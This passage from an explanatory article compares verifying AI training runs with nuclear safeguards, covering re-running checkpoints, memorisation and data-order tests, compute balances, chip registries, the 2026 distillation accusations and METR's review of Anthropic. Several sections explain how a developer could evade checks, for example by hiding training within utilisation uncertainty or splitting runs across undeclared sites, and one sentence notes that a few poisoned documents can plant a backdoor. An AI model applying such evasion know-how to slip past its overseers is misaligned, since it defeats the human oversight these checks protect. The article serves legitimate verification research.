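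2. It computes a hash of each checkpoint and record, and deposits the hashes where it cannot change them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight in the file produces a different code.
3. After the run ends, the verifier picks some segments at random.
4. For each of these, the developer hands over the two checkpoints, the data and the code. The verifier checks them against the hashes.
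5. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the updates and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint.

The hashes partly make up for the lack of a radioactive clock. If a developer deposited a hash in March, the checkpoint must have existed by March, although it could be older. The hashes also stop the developer from changing its account after learning which segments the verifier has picked. The verifier should confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the model the developer actually uses.

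Repeating a short segment of training from a known checkpoint gives a much more predictable result than repeating the whole run from a new random start. Two honest runs with the same data and settings but different random starts end up with different weights, so comparing a full repeat with the declared model would make little sense.

Training records can be forged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the problems researchers still have to solve, how to detect records designed to pass partial re-runs.

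### How many segments are enough?

Suppose that a fraction s of the segments is false, and that the verifier checks k segments picked at random. The chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a run has 1,000 segments and 50 of them are false, s is 0.05. Checking 60 segments then has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one false segment, and uses 6 per cent of the original run's computing. The exact chance is slightly higher because the verifier never picks the same segment twice. The table gives exact figures.

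| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 60 checks | With 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 46% | 97% |
| 50 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The verifier would have to check 950 segments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false one, which would take almost as much computing as the training did. Random checks can therefore show that most of a run took place as declared, but they cannot rule out one small change. The proposed analysis of North Korea's waste has a similar limit. It could probably detect a whole core discharged in 1989, but not a kilogram of extra plutonium.

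However, a small change to training can matter more than a few grams of plutonium. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of harmful documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model hardly grows with the model's size, so in a very large training run those documents could be a tiny fraction of the data.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the odds of catching a false declaration on three types of small neural network. For each type, they created 45 runs at each level of falsification, in which part of the declared training had never taken place. They then checked 10 random segments of 50 updates each.

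| Share of the run that never happened | Most that should pass, by the formula | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 per cent is above the limit mainly by chance. It represents 22 runs, and in 21 of them the 10 segments drawn included no false ones. By the formula, making 29 checks instead of 10 would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a run with a tenth of its training missing. Nguyen and colleagues also tampered with the updates in some runs and the data labels in others. None of those runs passed, because the tampering affected every segment.

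They also tried to spot false runs without repeating any training, by looking for odd patterns in the statistics the developer reported for each update. For runs with missing training, their detectors did little better than chance, so the verifier has to redo some of the computation.

### Telling rounding errors from false records

Even when the developer is honest, a re-run may not reproduce the declared weights exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 and then adds another 0.004, it rounds down each time and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips split large sums into parts, and different chips split them differently. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can build up over many training updates.

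Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

e = (distance between re-run end and declared end) / (distance between start and re-run end)

An e of 0 is a perfect match, and an e of 1 means the error is as large as the distance the weights moved. To choose a tolerance, the verifier trains its own model under the same plan, repeats some segments of that training, and multiplies the largest e by ten. For one of the three networks, an image classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a declared result could be wrong by most of the distance the weights moved and still pass.

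The method also required a lot of computing because the verifier had to do its own training run. Checking the 10 segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the entire procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model. That is acceptable for networks with at most 500,000 weights, but hardly for a model that took months to train.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set their tolerance using a short early stretch of training. They repeated the same training on ten different GPUs, the chips most developers use, and measured how much the honest results differed. They compared gradients, the adjustments the program calculates for each weight before updating it. They looked at the whole spread of differences rather than a single overall distance, which can hide large differences in a few weights.

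With fixed settings, the method wrongly rejected honest training less than 0.5 per cent of the time. If 0.5 per cent of honest segments failed, a verifier who checked 60 of them would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A single failed segment should therefore lead to a repeat measurement and questions to the developer, much as the IAEA treated its first discrepancies in 1992.

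The method accepted none of the manipulated runs that Su and colleagues tried, while proof-of-learning and a memorisation test from 2023 each accepted some. In one test on Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the developer needed to save evidence only once every 2,000 updates, which cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000. Checking added 14.3 per cent to the computing. But the method checks only for changes large enough to stand out in the gradients.

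Su and colleagues also designed it for a customer who pays another company to adapt an existing model. The customer writes the training plan and supplies the data, so the verifier can see both. A leading developer would be much less willing to show its data and code to a competitor or a rival government.

### Who runs the check, and where?

A swipe sample contains so little plutonium that North Korea lost nothing of value by giving one away, but a checkpoint from late in training is a complete working model. To check a segment of training, the verifier would need a copy of the model, which is what the developer most wants to protect, along with some of the developer's data and code. The developer could offer to repeat the segment on its own computers, but the verifier would then have to trust those computers.

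Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest repeating segments of the training run in a data centre that every party trusts to calculate correctly and leak nothing. They call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also list small trusted clusters of chips among the things states would still have to build. The trusted centre could be far smaller than the original, since it would repeat only a few per cent of the run and could work more slowly.

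*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that checks a training run on the developer's machines while it is going on, so the checkpoints don't have to be moved. The program records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. If k updates are false, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 1 per cent for one false update, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300.

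Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. These are much closer to realistic scale than the networks of Nguyen and colleagues, although the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training took at most 19% longer. The verifier receives a certificate and can ask whether a particular text was in the training data. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot alter a disguised checking program on its own computers. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, which Liu and Sharma built the system for, but a government with skilled engineers would be a much harder opponent.

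Cryptography may eventually make a trusted data centre unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every update in a training run and combine the proofs into a single certificate.

Such proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with 100 billion weights would need up to 10,000 seconds per update, and 100,000 updates could take about 30 years. Developers could share the work among many machines, but it would add to the computing needed for a training run that already occupies thousands of chips.

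Some proofs take less computation but cannot confirm a training transcript. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a secret model reaches a claimed score on chosen texts. This can show that someone has trained the model well, but not which data they used or in what order.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

With all of these methods, the developer supplies the records that the verifier tests. In 1992, by contrast, the IAEA's best evidence came from dust in the glove boxes, and the operators had not chosen what settled there. An AI chip could provide similar evidence if it recorded its own activity.

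Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, set out a scheme of this kind in 2023. A chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later collect the logs from a random sample of chips. For each logged hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and show where they belong in the transcript. The verifier could then rerun the training from the previous checkpoint and check whether it produces those weights, within the usual tolerance.

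This would tie the transcript to particular machines and dates. Without such logs, a verifier could confirm that a series of checkpoints follows from the declared data and code, but would not know which chips did the training. If a chip logged weights that did not fit anywhere in the transcript, the developer would have to explain the discrepancy, as North Korea did when its plutonium and waste did not match.

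It is hard to make chips whose logs both sides believe. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that weight snapshots were one to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates checking chip logs against training transcripts as needing research and development. Baker and colleagues warn that a state may not trust the chips' supplier, and that owners might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

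A separate device next to the chip might be quicker to introduce. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that saves snapshots of the chip's memory inside an enclosure that detects tampering. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Does a checkpoint fit the data it has just seen?

A verifier can also test a checkpoint without repeating any training. Language models partly memorise their training data, especially the most recent batches. If the transcript lists a batch of text just before a checkpoint, the model saved at that checkpoint should predict that text unusually well.

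Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud turned this into a test in 2023, which they called proof-of-training-data. The basic measurement compares the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on two sets of similar material:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the declared batch

Suppose the loss at one checkpoint is 2.50 on both the declared batch and the unseen text. At the next checkpoint, after training on the declared batch, it is 2.30 on the batch and 2.45 on the unseen text. Memorisation, the gap between the two losses, has risen from 0 to 0.15. If the developer had trained on something else, it should have stayed close to zero. The comparison with unseen text matters because a model gets better at predicting almost everything as training goes on.

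The memorisation test takes much less computation than repeating the updates, but in the IAEA's terms it checks only whether the declared list of data is correct, not whether it is complete. Liu and Sharma compared it with their own system by swapping, removing and adding training texts. The test was unreliable at detecting added texts, because a model can memorise everything on the declared list and still have learned from something else.

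Re-running a segment does not have this weakness. Undeclared data would have changed the weights, so a re-run with only the declared data should produce different ones. A verifier could use memorisation tests on every checkpoint as a quick screen, and re-run only a random sample of segments and any that look odd.

### The order of the data in a finished model

Traces of the training order survive in the finished model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed that language models predict texts seen late in training slightly better than those seen early. They named the effect after the palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing is still faintly visible under newer writing.

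Their test takes a random sample of the training texts, notes when the program used each one, and measures how well the finished model predicts it. It then calculates the correlation, r, between the two. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so a model that never went through that run should show no correlation except by chance. For n texts and a small r, the strength of the evidence is roughly

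t ≈ r × √n

Chance could easily produce a t of 2 but practically never produces a t of 10. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so a high t required many texts. With an r of 0.01, 10,000 texts give a t of only 1, while a million give a t of 10. Subtracting the predictions of an unrelated model could reduce the number of texts needed about tenfold, because it removes some of the variation between easy and difficult texts.

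The test found a real error in a declared training history. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published the training data and its order so that other researchers could study training. They trained some versions on a large text collection called the Pile and others on a copy with the duplicates removed. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the copy without duplicates. But its predictions followed the order of the original Pile, a match that would occur by chance with a probability of about 10^−60. The most likely explanation is a labelling mistake, as the developers had nothing obvious to gain from a false label. Researchers had been using the model for years, and the test could find the error only because the developers had published detailed records.

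The trace fades with further training but can last a long time. The team tested whether a model called OLMo still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It did, and the correlation had a probability below 10^−10 of arising by chance. For a newer version, after another 2.3 trillion tokens, that probability was below 10^−4, and the test needed four times as much text.

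A verifier would need to know the order of the training data, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The result would support the declared order of those articles, but it would provide little evidence about the rest of the data and could not rule out undeclared additions.

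### Knowledge of recent events

A simpler trace is a model's accuracy on questions about recent events. Suppose a developer declares that its data ended in June 2025. A verifier could ask the model 20 multiple-choice questions about later events, with four options each. Random guessing would give about five correct answers on average, and the chance of it giving 14 or more is about one in 34,000.

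Some events are predictable, so the verifier should also ask the same questions of another model whose training data is known to end earlier. The verifier would also have to disconnect the tested model from web search. If the tested model still did much better than the comparison model, it had probably learned from later text.

Like the americium dates, this evidence can contradict a declaration but cannot confirm it. If a model can describe an event that happened in October, some of its training data dates from October or later. If it cannot, training may still have continued past that date, using only older texts or later ones that did not mention the event. The test also cannot show whether the later text was used in the main training run or in a short round of additional training, which developers often do to update a model.

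### The distillation accusations of September 2026

A model may also show signs of distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. The most obvious sign is a chatbot that introduces itself by a competitor's name. This is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text from popular chatbots and a developer could collect it by accident. General similarity between models is also weak evidence, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

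Distillation became a diplomatic issue on 8 September 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. It also reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the claims an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China publicly rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

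In a public advisory, the agencies listed which American models each company had allegedly used, roughly when, and for which skills. They also described how the companies had hidden their identity by using resellers and shared accounts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's "most detailed public accounting to date" of the practice.

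This followed earlier claims of the same kind. Just Security, a law and policy website, writes that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made such accusations against Chinese firms earlier in the year. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that month that there was strong evidence of distillation.

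Nearly all the public evidence concerns accounts and traffic. It may well show that the companies collected large numbers of answers, plausibly for training. But the agencies' case against each company includes no tests of its models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this material went into training or how much it improved the results. American satellites had the same limitation in 1989, when they could show that North Korea's reactor was off but not what the operators did with the fuel.

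The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have contributed to the first versions of V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the period they give would still be too early. The error suggests that the agencies carelessly combined several episodes, but it does not refute the general accusation, since the list also includes older models such as GPT-4o.

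The advisory also calls DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure could therefore be correct for what it covers and still leave out much of what the model cost.

American companies could look for better evidence in the models themselves. Several of the accused firms publish their models' weights, so anyone can measure how well those models predict a given text. A company such as Anthropic could test whether a Chinese model predicts the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts better than similar answers it sent to ordinary customers. If it consistently did, its developer had probably trained it on the answers sent to the suspicious accounts. A negative result would mean less,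 because the model might have memorised too little to measure.

With a training transcript and a system like Liu and Sharma's, a verifier could check more directly whether particular answers from the American companies' logs were in the Chinese training data. The logs and the transcript would come from opposing parties, so neither side could produce a match alone. But the check would need both the logs and a verified record of the training data, and neither is public.

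## Could such checks reveal an AI training run that was never declared?

A developer could give a verifier an honest transcript of one training run and say nothing about a second. Re-running segments of the first would turn up no errors. To find the second, the verifier would have to compare how much computing the developer's chips could have done with how much the developer declared. The comparison could expose a large undeclared run on chips the verifier knows about, but it would probably miss a small one, and it cannot cover a data centre that nobody has reported.

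### The compute balance

The calculation resembles Albright's formula for the plutonium a reactor can make, which multiplies power, capacity factor and time. For a group of identical chips,

operations performed = N × S × u × T

N is the number of chips, S is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and T is the time in seconds. The factor u is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 1 because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another. The verifier then subtracts everything the developer has declared:

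unexplained work = N × S × u × T − (declared training + declared inference + other declared work)

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. For training, a rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

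Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run needs 6 × 10^24 operations. The developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of NVIDIA's H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, they do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second in total and finish the run in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days.

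Now suppose the chips were busy for 60 days, according to the logs. At the same utilisation, they did about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The declared run accounts for 6 × 10^24 of these and leaves about 1.5 × 10^25, enough to train the same model twice more. The developer has to explain what the chips did for the other 43 days.

### Where a hidden run could fit

The result depends heavily on utilisation, which a verifier may know only roughly.

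| Average utilisation | Work done in 60 days | Unexplained work | Extra runs of the declared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 |

The uncertainty matters even if the developer's account seems to balance. Suppose the developer declares enough other work to explain all 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation, but the chips really averaged 50 per cent. They would have done another 5.2 × 10^24 operations, almost enough to train a second copy of the model. With 100,000 chips, the same error would leave enough undeclared computation to train more than eight copies. South Africa's uranium accounts had the same weakness.

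The developer would most likely say that its chips spent the other 43 days serving users. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since the program does not adjust the weights. It often uses chips inefficiently, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If the developer declares 18 trillion tokens of inference at 10 per cent utilisation, that work takes about 42 days, which accounts for nearly all of the time. But if utilisation was actually 20 per cent, the same work would have taken 21 days. The chips would then have been free for another 21 days, more than the 17 needed to train a second model.

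A verifier therefore has to work out how fast the developer could have done the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching power meters and other sensors to the chips and looking for three signs of undeclared work: the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings does not match those jobs. Researchers would first have to predict the best possible utilisation and the expected power use for any given job, which Baker and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem in 2025. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their best methods for speeding up chips secret, so they may know much better than the verifier how fast a job can run.

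Inventing conversations would be a poor way to fill the gap, because the verifier could re-run a random sample of the declared answers, and invented ones would not match. Actually generating the extra answers with the model would use up the chip time the developer wanted for the hidden run. Computing an answer once and declaring it several times would take less chip time, so the verifier would also need to look for duplicates.

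Small runs are much harder to find. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.01 per cent of the original run. The whole cluster could do it in two and a half minutes, and 100 chips could do it in about four hours. American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens for distillation, and some of that training could be on this scale. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals mainly to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and warn that smaller jobs could go undetected within the margin of error. They also expect violations to become easier over time, as chips get faster and training methods need less computing.

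### Preventing training instead of measuring it

Scher and Thiergart propose avoiding part of the problem by limiting the connections between chips, so that the chips can serve users but cannot easily train a large model together. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow connection to the outside.

An example shows why this could work. When several groups of chips train one model, they have to share their adjustments to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, each update is 200 gigabytes. Text takes about four bytes per token. If the connection out of each group carried one megabyte per second, the group could send users 250,000 tokens a second, but sharing a single update would take more than two days, and sharing 100,000 would take over 600 years. A group could avoid this limit by training alone, but a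 group of 128 chips would need almost four years for the run in the example.

Better methods of distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites, would make the limit less effective. If the groups exchanged adjustments only once every 500 updates and compressed them tenfold, communication would take about 46 days in total. Scher and Thiergart call progress in distributed training a core difficulty for verification. Still, they think engineers could impose the limit with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but would not have to see any code, which makes the method less intrusive than most.

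### Chips that nobody declared

The compute balance covers only known chips. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their framework from one that the IAEA uses, treat hidden data centres as a separate problem. They note that a cheater will choose whichever route the verifier guards least well. A cheater could also split a run between a known data centre and a hidden one, so that neither part is large enough to attract attention. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the thresholds for each check, perhaps by half.

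Satellites can help find large data centres, but a state could hide one underground, under water or inside an ordinary-looking factory, or spread the work over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so a registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it until its owner destroys it.

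Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips picked at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

But random checks cannot find chips that were never in the registry. A state might manufacture chips secretly, smuggle them in or leave part of its existing stock undeclared. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A registry that missed half a per cent of 2 million chips would omit 10,000, enough to train the example model in 17 days.

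Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose registering chip factories and data centres as well as chips. They would combine the registry with tamper-resistant devices that sit beside the chips and report or restrict what the chips do. They accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could probably still govern the most powerful models. This conclusion depends on those models remaining expensive to train.

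Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method shows only the general area, which may make it more acceptable to the owner. But if someone extracts the key, another device can answer from the declared location while the chip is somewhere else.

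### Physical and digital evidence

The IAEA found evidence of undeclared reprocessing at Yongbyon even though it began work there six years after the reactor had started, but a verifier who arrived at a data centre that long after a training run might find nothing useful.

| | Plutonium at Yongbyon | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Dating | Americium builds up at a known rate | The owner can change the date on a file |
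| Removing traces | Washing usually leaves particles behind | Deleting and overwriting files can leave nothing |
| By-products | Radioactive waste that needs storage for decades | Heat that disperses almost immediately |
| Equipment | Graphite retains a trace of total neutron exposure | Ordinary chips keep no lasting record of their calculations |
| Repeating the process | Impossible for the original campaign | Possible for parts of a run, if the records survive |
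| Main equipment | A reactor that North Korea built itself | Chips from a small number of factories |
| Unknown sites | No samples | No logs |

North Korea could have made its plutonium look newer by purifying it again, but that would have required a working plant and left more waste. The owner of a computer file can make its date earlier or later in a few seconds, and copying the file leaves no mark on the original.

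Training also leaves no bulky waste. The finished weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a drive smaller than a fist. The closest equivalent is electricity use, which, like the vapour plume from Yongbyon's cooling tower, shows when the equipment was running but not what it was used for. Heat and electricity use are useful evidence only if someone measured them at the time.

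AI verification has to begin before the training it checks, because an agreement signed afterwards could not recreate the necessary records. Someone has to protect the meter readings and chip logs as the machines produce them, and the developer has to deposit hashes of its checkpoints during the run.

### How ready are the proposed checks?

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they had studied needed years of research before use. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of the technical methods, but thought states could start using methods based on people much sooner. The table summarises both assessments.

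| Method | Readiness when assessed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately | Requires access to data centres |
| Registry that follows chips from the factory | Uses familiar inspection methods | Existing chips are hard to trace |
| Power meters and other sensors | Research problems unsolved | Wide margins of error |
| Devices that record network traffic | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Could expose secrets |
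| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but are probably hackable | Owners might have to replace old chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Close to ready | Depends on what staff know and dare to say |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Built-in security features would give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but could be the most expensive to fix. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors avoid this expense because engineers can add them to existing chips. But a narrow margin of error might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

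Methods based on people could work because training a leading model involves so many of them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. If each of 287 people had, hypothetically, an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94 per cent. With only 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. The real chances would not be independent, because a government could select loyal staff, watch them closely and punish anyone who talked. A hidden project will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

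Of the options on this list, only intelligence agencies could search for hidden sites without the other side's cooperation. But a government accused of running a secret data centre could call the evidence fabricated, as North Korea did with the American satellite pictures of Yongbyon.

### Spying and trade secrets

A device that records traffic between chips could also copy a model or sabotage the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design with no internet connection, and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody has added anything. Developers often encrypt traffic to protect it from thieves, and the device can check that traffic only if it has the key.

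For the analysis, Baker and colleagues describe a small trusted cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the computers so that the developer cannot fake the result, while the developer controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it so that the verifier cannot copy the model. If the cluster can report only "pass" or "fail", very little information can escape, though the developer still has to trust its own guards.

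Aarne and Petrie offer another solution for rival blocs that do not trust each other's chips. Each bloc makes its own version of the monitoring processor, and the system locks if their outputs differ. A secret flaw in one processor would not be enough to defeat the check. This could double the cost of the security equipment, in their example from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

Governments may object on security grounds as well as commercial ones. A full list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Some of the proposed devices could shut down chips used to break the rules, and whoever controlled those devices could use them against a rival. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk. A state could still refuse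 access by calling a data centre a military site, as North Korea did with its suspected waste stores in 1993.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Although it was an outsider, METR was able to compare Anthropic's public report with the company's internal data. It had to deal with some of the same problems as a search for undeclared training runs, though it was not looking for any.

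According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included test scores for unreleased models and the training compute used in different areas.

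Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a figure above 2 considered plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

That is still below 2, so the public statement was not clearly false. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible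 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could reach this judgement only because it had seen the private report and other internal data. Brinsa writes that one of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Anthropic's staff can use a model for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released, so a verifier who counted only released models would miss both.

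This was still a much weaker test than a compute balance. Anthropic supplied the records and could decline individual requests, so METR might have missed a training run that was not in them. Bot Mutiny reports that the original plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached a conclusion.

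The public also saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. METR could say where the missing evidence had affected its conclusions, but readers had to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence meant.

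The IAEA's April 1993 report also left out the isotopic figures, but the agency had shown its evidence to the governments on its Board in a closed session. Other evaluators or legislators could similarly review the evidence about AI training in confidence, without giving competitors the details. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

Anthropic has said it will go further voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its computing. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea of giving independent evaluators employee-level access.

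### What developers have to declare by law

METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. An October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

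The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. This duty took effect in August 2025. It applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report on new models when they release them. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. As passed, the law does not require them to announce each training run.

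The example model, at 6 × 10^24 operations, is below all of these thresholds. The 1.5 × 10^25 unexplained operations would exceed the European threshold only if the developer had used most of them on a single model. Neither the European nor the Californian law, as passed, requires a developer to account for all of its chips' time.
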